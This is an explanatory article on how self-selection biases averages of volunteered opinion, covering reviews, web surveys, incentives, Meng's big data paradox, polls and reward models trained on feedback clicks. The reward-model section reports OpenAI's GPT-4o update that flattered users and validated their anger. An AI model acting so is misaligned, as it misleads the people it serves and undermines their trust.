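# Summarizing collective opinion when the people giving it selected themselves

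## What an average of volunteers' opinions measures

Self-selection happens when people decide for themselves whether to give an opinion, as they do with online reviews, star ratings, open web surveys, public consultations and the thumbs-up buttons under chatbot answers. An aggregator is a person or system that turns many opinions into one figure, ranking or text. Most aggregators are meant to describe more people than those who responded. Whether they can depends on how the people who responded differ from those who didn't.

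Suppose 700 of a hotel's 1,000 guests leave satisfied and 300 leave dissatisfied. If 2% of the satisfied guests and 8% of the dissatisfied guests write reviews, the hotel gets 14 positive reviews and 24 negative ones. Only 37% of its reviews are positive, although 70% of its guests were satisfied and every reviewer was honest.

The two percentages are invented, but *Customer Motivation and Response Bias in Online Reviews*, a study of hotel customers, found that their intention to post a review does vary with how satisfied they were. When satisfied customers are more likely to post, the average is too high instead.

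The 1,000 guests are the target population, meaning everyone whose opinion the summary should describe, whether or not they answered. The 38 reviewers are the respondents. The response rate is the share of a group that gives an opinion. The overall rate here is 3.8%, which doesn't show that the rate was 2% in one group and 8% in the other.

Some surveys never define a target population. About 170,000 people completed the Dutch web survey 21minuten.nl within six weeks in 2006. Anyone could take part, so its organizers had not defined a population. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, had to assume that the target population was all 12.8 million Dutch adults to calculate a response rate, which came to 1.3%.

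A little notation helps from here on. Let Y be a guest's opinion, 1 for satisfied and 0 for dissatisfied, and let R be 1 if the guest writes a review and 0 otherwise. A future customer wants to know E[Y], the average of Y over all guests, which is 0.70. The average of the reviews estimates something else, E[Y | R = 1], the average of Y among those who answered:

E[Y | R = 1] = (0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.08) = 0.014 / 0.038 ≈ 0.37

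Bethlehem gives the general version. Suppose each person k in a population of N has some chance ρ_k of answering, and ρ̄ is the average of those chances. The respondents' average then comes out, in expectation, at roughly

(1/N) × Σ (ρ_k / ρ̄) × Y_k

The volunteers' average is an average over the whole population, with each person weighted in proportion to their willingness to answer. Each satisfied hotel guest counts as about half a guest (0.02 / 0.038) and each dissatisfied guest as slightly more than two (0.08 / 0.038), so a dissatisfied guest has four times the weight of a satisfied one.

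A low response rate does not by itself distort the result. If 2% of each group had written reviews, the hotel would have 14 positive reviews and 6 negative ones, so 70% would be positive. The error comes from the link between people's opinions and whether they respond, and its size depends on the strength of that link.

### When an aggregator can ignore the selection

Suppose the hotel records the purpose of each trip. Of the 400 business guests, 200 were satisfied, and of the 600 holidaymakers, 500 were. This time, 10% of business guests and 2% of holidaymakers write a review, and within each group the satisfied and the dissatisfied are equally likely to write. The business guests leave 20 positive reviews and 20 negative, and the holidaymakers leave 10 positive and 2 negative. So 30 of the 52 reviews are positive, or 58%, which is again wrong, since 70% of all guests were satisfied.

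This time the hotel can repair the figure. It takes the positive share within each group (50% and 83%) and combines the two by the groups' true shares of the guest list (40% and 60%), which gives 70%. The name for this is post-stratification. It works here because selection is ignorable: among people alike in the recorded traits, answering is unrelated to the opinion held. With X for the recorded traits, the condition is

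P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X)

Under the original pattern, 2% of satisfied guests and 8% of dissatisfied guests write reviews, whatever brought them to the hotel. Business guests leave 4 positive and 16 negative reviews, and holidaymakers leave 10 positive and 8 negative. The same correction moves the estimate from 37% to 41%, still 29 points below the true figure. Opinions in this case are missing not at random, meaning that whether an opinion gets recorded depends on the opinion itself, even among people alike in the recorded traits. The hotel cannot tell from the reviews alone which situation it is in, because quite different sets of guests could have produced the same 38 reviews.

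The vocabulary goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which set out conditions under which an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. In the easiest case in Rubin's scheme, everyone has the same probability of being missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of an online textbook, calls this "missing completely at random". An aggregator who publishes a plain average of volunteers' opinions as the population's opinion is relying on something close to this case, usually without having thought about it.

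Feedback on chatbots looks more like the hotel's original pattern. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) treat thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as missing not at random, arguing that users click mostly when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. They took chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already graded, about 62% of them as good, and simulated users who rate only some of them. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones, only 26% of the clicks were positive. Across their settings, the error in the plain average ranged from 2.5 points, when satisfaction didn't affect clicking, to 43 points, when the ratio was as high as thirty to one. The simulation assumes the bias and uses GPT-4's grades in place of people's opinions, so these figures show how much error a given bias would cause,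 but they don't measure how biased real users are.

### Who answers, how the answers are combined, how the result is worded

Self-selection distorts the result when people decide whether to answer. An aggregator can distort it further when combining the answers and when wording the summary. These steps are worth considering separately because fixing a problem at one doesn't fix problems at the others.

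Bethlehem gives an example of a problem at the answering step. In 2005, a Dutch literary prize let the public choose the book of the year on a website, and voters could write in a title that had not been nominated. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72% of them wrote in a new translation of the Bible. Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper had campaigned for it, which the rules allowed. A more careful count of those votes would not have given a better estimate of the Dutch public's taste.

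The hotel example also assumes that people who answer give their real opinion, which is not always true. Han and Anderson (2025), in *The Platform Matters*, studied customers who had filled in a satisfaction survey and were then invited to post a review on TripAdvisor or Google Travel. Only some posted, and the platform affected both how likely they were to post and the rating they gave. In paid online surveys, some respondents give bogus answers. Bailey and Brick (2024), in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, a brief for a US government agency, mention a study of one volunteer panel in which more than 5% of respondents claimed to have a license to operate a nuclear submarine. According to Pew Research Center (2026), bogus respondents are mainly a problem for polls that recruit volunteers online, and polls that recruit offline by random sampling are generally immune.

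How to combine the answers is a separate choice, and it can mislead even when everybody has answered. If all 1,000 guests reported and the aggregator published only the majority verdict, the hotel would be listed as "satisfactory", and readers would not see that 300 guests were unhappy. The same rule applied to the 38 reviews gives the opposite verdict. Condensing reviews into a paragraph with a language model also involves this choice, for example in how much space a complaint from two reviewers gets, and it is harder for a reader to tell what rule was followed.

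The wording of a summary can also introduce an error. If 14 of 38 reviewers were satisfied, it is wrong to write that "37% of guests were satisfied" or, as a prose summary is likely to, that "guests were mostly dissatisfied". Both statements attribute to guests what is known only of reviewers.

Stating a margin of error can make this worse. If 37% of 38 randomly chosen people were satisfied, the usual 95% margin would be about 15 points either way. An aggregator who applied that margin to the hotel's reviews would report a range of 22% to 52%, well below the true figure of 70%. At a conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollster Gary Langer quoted the association's own guidance that a margin of sampling error on a volunteer sample "is misleading" and that claims of representativeness should be avoided (Langer, 2026, *Opt-in Online Research*).

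### Reward models average opinions too

AI developers also collect opinions to train models, and they face the same difficulty. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. People rank alternative outputs of a language model. Where several people judged the same output, the developer merges their judgments, perhaps by majority rule. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that assigns a score to any output, and finally adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that in the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the answers' scores: P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where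 r is the score and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Those choices all come from people who gave judgments, so the scores reflect the respondents' preferences, and any differences between the respondents and the target population carry over into the reward model and then into the language model's behavior.

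Developers who pay annotators at least decide whom to hire, although Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences among annotators can still leave a model poorly aligned with the population it should serve. Users who click feedback buttons inside a product select themselves, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, as with the hotel, one chatbot answer satisfies 70% of users but the dissatisfied are four times as likely to click, so only 37% of its ratings are thumbs-up. A second answer satisfies only 50% of users, but satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, so 50% of its ratings are thumbs-up. A reward model trained on these ratings will score the worse answer higher.

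Some answers attract more feedback than others. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this point about signals such as whether a user copies a response, and adds that a user may be happy with a response without copying it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots in commercial use, reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and reacted only to the concrete answer at the end. Models that learned from those ratings came to favor long answers over clarifying questions.

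Companies have trained models on such data. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company thought the user feedback had probably amplified the shift, along with other changes made at the same time. The episode does not show whether self-selection contributed, since a random sample of users might have enjoyed the flattery just as much.

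### What a random sample does about it

Random sampling takes the choice away from the respondent. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the hotel drew 38 names at random from its guest list and all 38 people answered, R would be independent of Y, and E[Y | R = 1] would equal E[Y]. The result would still differ from 70% by chance, often by several percentage points and occasionally by 15 or more, but the results of repeated draws would center on 70%.

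The 2006 Dutch election gives some idea of the practical difference. Bethlehem reports that three web-panel polls, weighted to reduce bias, missed the parties' seat counts by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 seats, even though they interviewed people the day before the vote. A study that drew its sample from the population register and interviewed people face to face in the weeks before the election missed by an average of 0.4 seats. This is only one election, and the studies differed in interview method as well as sampling.

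People drawn at random can still refuse to take part. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) covers a panel that now recruits by mailing randomly selected US addresses. In the survey of May and June 2026, 87% of the panelists invited took part, but the response rate falls to 3% when it accounts for everyone who ignored the recruitment survey, declined to join or later dropped out. That is lower than the imaginary hotel's response rate. Bailey and Brick therefore distinguish a random sample from random contact, which is all that most pollsters achieve. In one earlier Pew poll that they cite, people with postgraduate degrees were overrepresented by 12 percentage points.

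Contacting people at random limits self-selection bias, even though those contacted still choose whether to respond. The few hundred people who answer a survey open to millions can be the most eager in the country. If the pollster instead writes to a few thousand randomly chosen people, the respondents are only the more eager members of an ordinary group, and their opinions are likely to be less extreme.

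Most opinion data lacks even this protection. Jerit and Barabas (2023) describe the growing availability of "opt-in" samples, whose members arrive through advertisements, pop-ups and similar invitations, and Pew Research Center (2023) adds websites that offer rewards for taking surveys. These samples are attractive because they are cheap and quick to collect. Reviews, consultation responses and thumbs-up clicks are even less like a conventional survey sample, since typically no one has drawn up a list of people to ask.

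## Why some people give opinions and others stay silent

To leave a review, a person has to buy the product, form an opinion of it and make the effort to write. People drop out at every step, and the remaining ratings typically form a J shape, with a small peak at one star, a dip in the middle and a tall peak at five. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected more than four million Amazon ratings of books, DVDs and videos. Between 72% and 78% of the ratings in each category were four or five stars. Even among products that averaged about three stars, most had a mix of high and low ratings.

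J-shaped ratings don't prove self-selection, because people may really love or hate most of what they buy, or may exaggerate when they write. To get ratings from people who had not volunteered them, Hu and colleagues gave 66 students a randomly chosen music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, and asked them to rate it on a website that looked like Amazon's. Sixty did. Their ratings had a single peak in the middle and averaged 3.12 stars, with 7% giving one star and 3% giving five. Amazon's ratings of the same CD were J-shaped and averaged 3.54 stars, with 17% giving one star and almost half giving five.

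If tastes in music were naturally polarized, the students' ratings should have been polarized too. But the comparison covered only one CD, the students may have had different tastes from Amazon's customers, and none of the students had paid for the CD. The gap of 0.42 stars also has more than one cause, because Amazon's reviewers had chosen both to buy the CD and to review it, while the students had chosen neither.

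### Buyers already expect to like the product

People who can't stand a singer rarely buy the singer's CDs, so they never get the chance to review them. This is acquisition bias, which Hu and colleagues call purchasing bias. They put it into a small model together with the choice to write. Each person would get some value from the product, and these values follow a normal curve around the population's average, q, with standard deviation σ. Only people whose value exceeds the price, p, buy. Buyers write a review only if their value is below a lower threshold, a, or above an upper one, b. With many reviews, the published average then exceeds q by

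σ × [φ(p′) − φ(a′) + φ(b′)] / [Φ(a′) − Φ(p′) + 1 − Φ(b′)]

Here p′, a′ and b′ are the distances of p, a and b from q in standard deviations, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The denominator is the share of the population that writes a review.

Suppose the whole population would give a CD 3 stars on average, with a standard deviation of 1. People who would value it at less than 2 stars don't buy it, and buyers write a review only if they value it below 2.5 or above 4. Buyers would then average 3.29 stars, and reviewers 3.43. About two-thirds of the error comes from who buys the CD, and the rest from which buyers write reviews. Other thresholds would give a different split, and the two biases can cancel out. The model also assumes that people know in advance how much they will like a product, so it leaves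 out buyers who end up disappointed.

Whether acquisition bias is an error depends on the target population. A hotel that wants to know how its guests felt can ignore it, because the hotel isn't asking about people who never stayed there. But it matters a good deal to a shopper who wonders whether a typical person would enjoy the CD. Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, in *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, treat the equivalent bias in employer reviews as unavoidable, since only people who took the job can describe it. An aggregator can still say that the rating comes from people who chose the product, rather than present it as a prediction that the reader will like it.

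### Strong opinions motivate people to write

Writing a review takes time and brings the writer little, so people tend to do it when they have something to brag or moan about. The resulting surplus of very high and very low ratings is called extremity bias, or under-reporting bias when the focus is on the missing moderate opinions. In the CD experiment, the students also reported how strongly they felt about their rating and how willing they would be to post it on Amazon. Strength of feeling and willingness to post had a correlation of 0.62, though stated willingness is only a rough guide to what people do.

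Much of the early research used Amazon data, so the J shape might have been peculiar to Amazon. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, compiled over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that most reviews on most platforms were highly polarized. The degree of polarization varied with how selective a platform's customers were about what they reviewed, which would be hard to explain if the J shape only reflected people's experiences. Their experiments and surveys also pointed to self-selection by people with extreme opinions as an important cause, and they found that this self-selection makes reviews less informative.

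Public ratings alone can't show how the silent customers felt. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, had private ratings as well. A hotel group with more than 4,000 hotels emailed guests a satisfaction survey after their stay, and Karaman could see the answers of 389,789 guests whether or not they went on to post a review on the group's website. When guests finished the survey, the group asked a random quarter of them to post one. Karaman's estimates imply these posting rates:

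| Private rating (out of 10) | Posted without a request | Posted after a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Without a request, the angriest guests were more than six times as likely to post as the lukewarm ones, and more than twice as likely as the delighted ones. Yet the average of these unprompted reviews was slightly too high. For a typical hotel in the data, Karaman's simulation gives 4.50 stars for unprompted reviewers, against 4.41 for all the guests who took the survey. The average was too high because there were many more delighted guests than furious ones. About 35% of guests gave the top rating and only 5% gave 4 or less. For the imaginary hotel of the previous section, where 30% of guests were dissatisfied, the average was too low. So an aggregator who knows only that angry customers are the most likely to post can't tell which way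 the average is off.

The usual explanation for missing moderate opinions is that people with moderate experiences get less out of sharing them. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, propose instead that these people drop out of the pool of potential reviewers sooner. If they are right, a late request for a review should reach mainly people who still feel strongly.

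### Early buyers differ from later ones

Fans of an author tend to be the first to buy a new book. *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews* (Li and Hitt, 2007) models how this affects ratings over time. Each shopper has a liking, x, for what is visible before purchase, such as the author's name, and forms a view, q, of the book's quality after reading it. The benefit of buying is x + τq − price, where τ is the weight shoppers give to quality. Nobody knows q in advance, so the first shoppers use a low guess, and later ones use the average of the ratings posted so far.

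Because all the first shoppers make the same guess about quality, the ones who buy are those with the highest x. Their ratings differ from the population's average by an expected

ρ × σ_q × (x̄_early − x̄) / σ_x

where ρ is the correlation between x and q, σ_q and σ_x are the spreads of q and x, and x̄_early and x̄ are the average liking among early buyers and among everyone. If fans also enjoy the book more than other people do, ρ is positive, and early ratings are too high and later decline. For some commercial software, early adopters may be unusually sensitive to defects, which would make ρ negative and early ratings too low. The bias disappears if ρ is zero or if everyone buys at the start.

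Shoppers who take inflated early ratings at face value will sometimes buy a book they don't enjoy. Their disappointed reviews can temporarily push the average below its long-run level. In Li and Hitt's model, this dip appears only if shoppers fail to correct for the early bias, so they use it to test whether shoppers make that correction.

They looked for these patterns in Amazon's reviews of 2,203 hardback books, following each book's running average from publication. The average fell over time for 70.8% of the books, rose for 18.2% and showed no clear trend for 11%. The curve that best fits the whole sample is

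average rating = 3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156t)

with t in weeks since publication. By this curve, a book starts at about 4.3 stars and loses half of its early surplus in four and a half weeks. Authors' friends might have written the first reviews, but leaving out each book's first five reviews made almost no difference. Books by authors with more earlier titles were more likely to decline, as one would expect if fans were responsible. Of the 1,560 books with falling averages, 427 dipped below their long-run level. The dip typically lasted from week 6 to week 19, at about 0.16 stars below that level.

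The share of books with a trend may be too high. Neighboring points on a running average are based on mostly the same reviews, so random variation can look like a trend. But chance should produce about as many rises as falls, and falls were almost four times as common. An aggregator that summarizes a book's first month of reviews is therefore mainly describing the opinions of the people who were keenest to read it.

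### People read other reviews before they write

Guests who posted on the hotel group's website without being asked had to go through a page that showed the hotel's average rating and its latest eight reviews, which guests who posted on request did not see. Karaman compared what both groups posted with what they had said in private. Among guests who had privately given a rating of 6 out of 10, which corresponds to three stars, 91% of those who posted on request gave three stars, compared with 56% of those who posted unprompted. Another 23% of the unprompted reviewers gave four stars.

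Some of this difference may come from convenience, because the request form already had the converted private rating filled in. But unprompted reviewers shifted their public ratings toward the hotel's existing average, and they shifted them more when their private ratings were further from it. Karaman calls this conformity. Their public ratings reflected their own experience less accurately, but the distribution of those ratings came closer to that of all the surveyed guests, because conformity pulled some extreme ratings toward the middle.

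Earlier reviews can also affect whether people write their own. On Airbnb, hosts and guests review each other, and until July 2014 whoever wrote second could read the other's review before writing. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports an experiment in which Airbnb hid reviews until both sides had written or the deadline had passed. Hiding reviews led more people to write them, partly because they were curious about what the other side had said. Reviewers also retaliated less and returned fewer favors, which lowered ratings.

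An AI-written summary can have such an effect too. *The Effect of Review Summary*, by Cheng, Gao and colleagues, compared reviews of hotels on TripAdvisor, which had introduced AI-generated summaries, with reviews of the same hotels on Expedia. After the change, TripAdvisor's reviews became fewer and shorter, and average ratings rose, mainly because there were fewer strongly negative reviews. An aggregator that publishes its summary next to the review form may therefore change the opinions it later summarizes.

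### Asking customers, or paying them

Asking people to post changes who posts as well as how many do. In Karaman's data, a request multiplied the posting rate of the angriest guests by about 40 and that of the lukewarm guests by about 160. Few companies should expect rates this high, because the guests had just completed a survey, and people who have agreed to one small favor are more likely to agree to another.

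To measure how well the reviewers' ratings matched those of all the surveyed guests, Karaman used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ α_s × log(α_s / r_s)

Here α_s is the share of all surveyed guests who gave private rating s, and r_s is the share of reviewers who did. A score of 0 means the two distributions are identical. Unprompted reviewers scored 0.078, and those who had received a request scored 0.016. However, requests did not bring the average closer to the 4.41 stars of all surveyed guests. It was 4.52 with requests and 4.50 without. The requests would therefore help a website that shows how many people gave each rating, but not one that shows only the average.

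Karaman's study also compares reviewers only with people who answer surveys, who may differ from other guests. Everyone in the study was a loyalty program member who had already answered a survey, and only about 2% of survey invitations got an answer.

Karaman also found that requests to post on the hotel group's own site reduced one-star reviews on TripAdvisor by 48%, which would mean that collecting opinions in one place can distort them in another. That figure is unreliable because the hotels in the trial made these requests for only one week, while the count covered 120 days, and the estimates imply a drop from about 44 one-star reviews to 27 across 151 hotels.

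Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, has a give-to-get rule that requires first-time visitors who have viewed three items, such as salaries or reviews, to submit a review before they can see more. Marinescu and colleagues compared reviews written right after this demand with voluntary ones, in a sample of 188,623 US reviews from 2013 to 2016. After they adjusted for the reviewers' age, education, industry and other traits, voluntary reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five. They averaged only 0.035 stars higher, but that was enough to change some rankings. For example, advertising and marketing ranked above consulting in the voluntary reviews and below it in the others.

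Glassdoor did not assign people to the rule at random, and visitors who encounter it may differ from those who come to the site to write a review. Some of the "voluntary" reviewers had also encountered the rule on an earlier visit, which would make the measured difference too small. Andrew Chamberlain, a co-author of the study, worked for Glassdoor and had already argued for the rule in *Give to Get* (2017), the company's analysis of more than 116,000 reviews.

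The same team then ran a randomized test with 639 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some had to rate their main employer to get paid for the study, and others could decline. With no further incentive, 67% of those with a choice gave a rating. Adding 15 cents to the base payment of 20 cents raised this to 84%. A reminder that the review would help other people raised it to 82%, although that increase could more easily be due to chance.

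Voluntary ratings without an incentive were more negative than compulsory ones, whereas on Glassdoor the voluntary reviews had been more extreme in both directions. With either of the two incentives that attracted more reviewers, the researchers no longer detected a difference between voluntary and compulsory ratings. This is weak evidence that those incentives removed the difference, because each condition had only about 50 people and the researchers also detected no difference with the three incentives that failed to attract more reviewers. The appeal to help others also made ratings more negative, even among people who were required to give one.

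Fradkin and Holtz, who worked for Airbnb during part of the study, report a much larger experiment in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (2022). Between 2014 and 2016, Airbnb randomly divided about 655,000 listings that had bookings but no reviews into two equal groups. Airbnb sent a reminder to guests who had not written a review after eight or nine days, and in one group the reminder offered a $25 coupon for a review. The coupon raised the review rate from 24.2% to 37.1% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. The share of five-star reviews fell from 63% to 58%, while three- and four-star reviews became more common and the share of one-star reviews hardly changed.

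These figures imply that the extra reviews averaged about 4.3 stars, if the coupon did not affect what the other guests wrote. So the guests whom the coupon persuaded were a little less happy than the other reviewers, but few had had a terrible experience. They were also not a random selection of the silent guests. Reviews of the coupon listings came from shorter and cheaper trips than reviews of the other listings, which suggests that the offer appealed to people on a budget. Even when the coupon was on offer, 63% of guests wrote nothing.

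The extra reviews did not increase the number of nights sold or hosts' revenue. This may be partly because Airbnb showed no average until a listing had three ratings, and then rounded it to the nearest half star, so a difference of 0.07 stars would usually not have been visible.

Payment can also change what people write. In *Why It's Wise to Pay Customers to Write Reviews* (2022), an interview published by the American Marketing Association, a researcher explains that incentives can make writing a review more enjoyable and the review itself more positive. Fradkin and Holtz found something similar on Airbnb, where a coupon drew reviews from less satisfied guests, who rated their stays rather generously. Reviews from the coupon group corresponded to worse stays than other reviews with the same number of stars.

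In all three field studies, requests or incentives changed the average rating by less than a tenth of a star. This may be because missing moderate opinions have little effect on averages on these websites, or because the people who would have moved the average still didn't answer. None of these studies can rule out the second explanation.

### Writing tools make reviewing easier

If people stay silent because writing is a chore, a tool that writes for them should bring in new reviewers. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, which made it possible to test this. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025), a conference paper, compares TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with those of hotels in Germany and France. It subtracts the change in reviewing in Germany and France from the change in Italy, which removes any trend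 common to all three countries. Access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews people wrote on desktop devices.

The full article appeared in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing* in June 2026. It covers 1,930 hotels in Italy and 2,979 in Germany, France, Spain and Greece, according to Nordqvist's *Hotel reviews changed when ChatGPT became available, study of Italian ban finds* (2026). *AI-written reviews are more extreme* (2026), a summary of the article in the newsletter Science Says, reports that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews by 2% and their length by 9%, in a sample of 117,816 reviews. The text also became more subjective, and the wording of one- and two-star reviews became more negative.

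Only the increase in the number of reviews directly concerns who speaks up, and that increase is small. Even if every additional review had given one star, an average of 4 stars would have fallen only to 3.94. The harsher wording of low-rated reviews is harder to interpret, because ChatGPT may have sharpened complaints that people would have posted anyway or helped some angrier guests to post. As Nordqvist notes, the study does not identify which reviews people wrote with AI.

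The ban also didn't block everyone. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italians looked for ways around it and often succeeded, and guests who wrote from another country never lost access. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. The test also dates from a time when far fewer people used AI tools than today, so it is little help in estimating how many additional reviews people now write because of AI.

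### People whom no request reaches

A company can request reviews only from its customers, so these requests can't correct for the bias in who becomes a customer. In the example with the CD, if every buyer answered a request, the average would fall from 3.43 to 3.29 stars, still above the population's average of 3. Airbnb could offer its coupon only to people who had booked, so it didn't collect the opinions of travelers who disliked the photographs and stayed elsewhere. Early-buyer bias also remains. Even if a publisher persuades all of a book's first readers to write reviews, those reviews reflect only the opinions of fans.

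Rules against fake reviews also exclude people who never became customers. CE Report's *Italy tightens controls on hotel, restaurant reviews* (2026) describes an Italian law under which a valid review must come from someone who used the service and must appear within 30 days. This should make it harder to post invented reviews. Learning what non-customers would think takes a different method, such as selecting people at random whether or not they are customers. Hu and colleagues avoided acquisition bias by giving the CD to people who had not chosen it.

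## How large the error is, and why more answers do not remove it

Self-selection raised the average rating of Karaman's hotels by less than a tenth of a star, but it made the imaginary hotel's share of positive reviews 33 points too low. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives a formula for the size of such errors. The formula is an identity, meaning that it holds exactly for any set of accurate answers, however people came to give them.

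### Three factors determine the error

If the hotel's satisfied guests had been as likely to write reviews as its other guests, 70% of its 38 reviews, or 26.6, would have been positive. Only 14 were, and the shortfall of 12.6 is 33% of the 38 reviews, which is the error of 33 points.

Meng's derivation does the same with averages over the whole population. The average of R × Y is 0.014, because only the 14 satisfied reviewers score 1 on both. With no link between reviewing and satisfaction, it would equal the average of R times the average of Y, or 0.038 × 0.70 = 0.0266. The difference, −0.0126, is the covariance of R and Y. Dividing it by f, the fraction of the population that answered, gives the error:

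error = −0.0126 / 0.038 ≈ −0.33

A covariance is the correlation between two quantities multiplied by both their standard deviations. The standard deviation of R, which is always 0 or 1, is √(f(1 − f)). With ρ now standing for the correlation between answering and opinion, and σ for the standard deviation of opinion, the error becomes

error = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

For the hotel, this is −0.144 × 5.03 × 0.458 ≈ −0.33.

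The last factor, σ, measures how much people disagree. If every guest had been satisfied, σ would be zero and a single review would give the right answer. The middle factor depends on the share of the population that answers. It is about 5 when 3.8% answer, about 32 when 0.1% answer, and 0 when everyone does. The correlation is negative here because satisfied guests were less likely to write reviews.

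A correlation of −0.14 is stronger than it sounds, because ρ can't get far from zero when few people answer. Even if all 38 reviewers had been dissatisfied, ρ would have been only −0.30. If 1% of an evenly divided population answers, ρ can't be further from zero than about 0.1, even when every respondent holds the same opinion.

The error also has a more intuitive measure, the effective sample size. This is the number of randomly chosen respondents that would give an equally accurate estimate. A random sample of m people typically misses by about σ/√m, so setting that equal to the actual error gives

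effective sample size ≈ (σ / error)² = f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ²

For the hotel, the result is (0.458 / 0.332)² ≈ 1.9, so the 38 reviews are about as good for estimating how many guests were satisfied as asking two guests picked at random.

### Why collecting more reviews doesn't help

Suppose a chain owns 100 such hotels, with 100,000 guests and the same response rates. It gets 3,800 reviews, of which 37% are positive. The error is still 33 points and the effective sample size is still about 2, because f, ρ and σ haven't changed. But the usual 95% margin of error gets smaller with more reviews, falling from about 15 points to 1.5. The chain would report a range of 35% to 38%. Like the single hotel's range, this misses the true 70%, but it looks far more trustworthy.

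Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". A small sample at least has a wide margin of error. If the bias is twice the standard error, the usual 95% interval contains the true value about half the time, but if the bias is five times the standard error, the interval almost never contains it.

Persuading a larger share of guests to write raises f and so lowers the middle factor, but it reduces the error only if it brings the ratio of the two response rates closer to one. Suppose reminders double both rates, to 4% of satisfied guests and 16% of dissatisfied ones. The single hotel now has 76 reviews, of which 28, or 37%, are positive, the same share as before. The middle factor has fallen from 5.0 to 3.5, but the correlation has strengthened from −0.14 to −0.21. Even if every dissatisfied guest and a quarter of the satisfied ones wrote, giving 475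 reviews, 37% would still be positive.

The role of population size is less obvious, because pollsters can normally ignore it. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup: if the cook has stirred well, one spoonful is enough, whatever the size of the pot. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. As N grows, this shrinks just fast enough to offset the growth of the middle factor. When people select themselves, nothing forces ρ to shrink. With 1,000 respondents, an evenly divided population and a correlation of 0.01, the identity gives:

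| Population | Error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 5 points | about 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 points | about 10 |

Keeping the correlation fixed is a strong assumption, though. A correlation of 0.01 means that people with one opinion are 6% more likely to answer than people with the other in the smallest of these populations, and almost twice as likely in the largest. If the ratio between the response rates stays the same instead, as it did for the hotel chain, the error in points doesn't grow with the population. It grows only relative to the standard error of a random sample of the same size. Measured in those standard errors, it is ρ × √(N − 1), which is about 4.5 for the single hotel and 45 for the chain. Meng calls this growth the law of large populations.

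Very large datasets can still be useful if they cover most of the population. According to Harvard's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’*, a US Census official once asked Meng and other statisticians whether they would prefer a representative sample of 5% of the population or tax records of unknown quality covering 80%. They chose the sample, even when the official raised the 80% to 90%. Meng's paper gives a more qualified answer for a similar choice, between a database covering 80% of people and a 1% survey that 60% of those contacted answer. The database gives the better average unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's, or about 13 times if it covers only half the population. Reviews and feedback clicks lack this advantage because they usually come from a few percent of users at most.

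### Small differences in willingness to answer a poll

Elections show the preferences of voters who didn't answer a poll. Meng compared the 2016 results in each US state with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering and supporting Donald Trump. By Meng's rough guess, all the polls in the last weeks of that campaign together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With a correlation of −0.005, an estimate from that many answers is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. Treating the answers as a random sample would give a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but a realistic margin would be about 5.

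A small difference in response rates is enough to produce such a correlation. If voters are evenly divided and 0.95% of Trump's supporters answer, compared with 1.05% of everyone else, he gets 47.5% of the answers. Pollsters adjust their raw answers before publishing, so this calculation doesn't describe the error in published polls.

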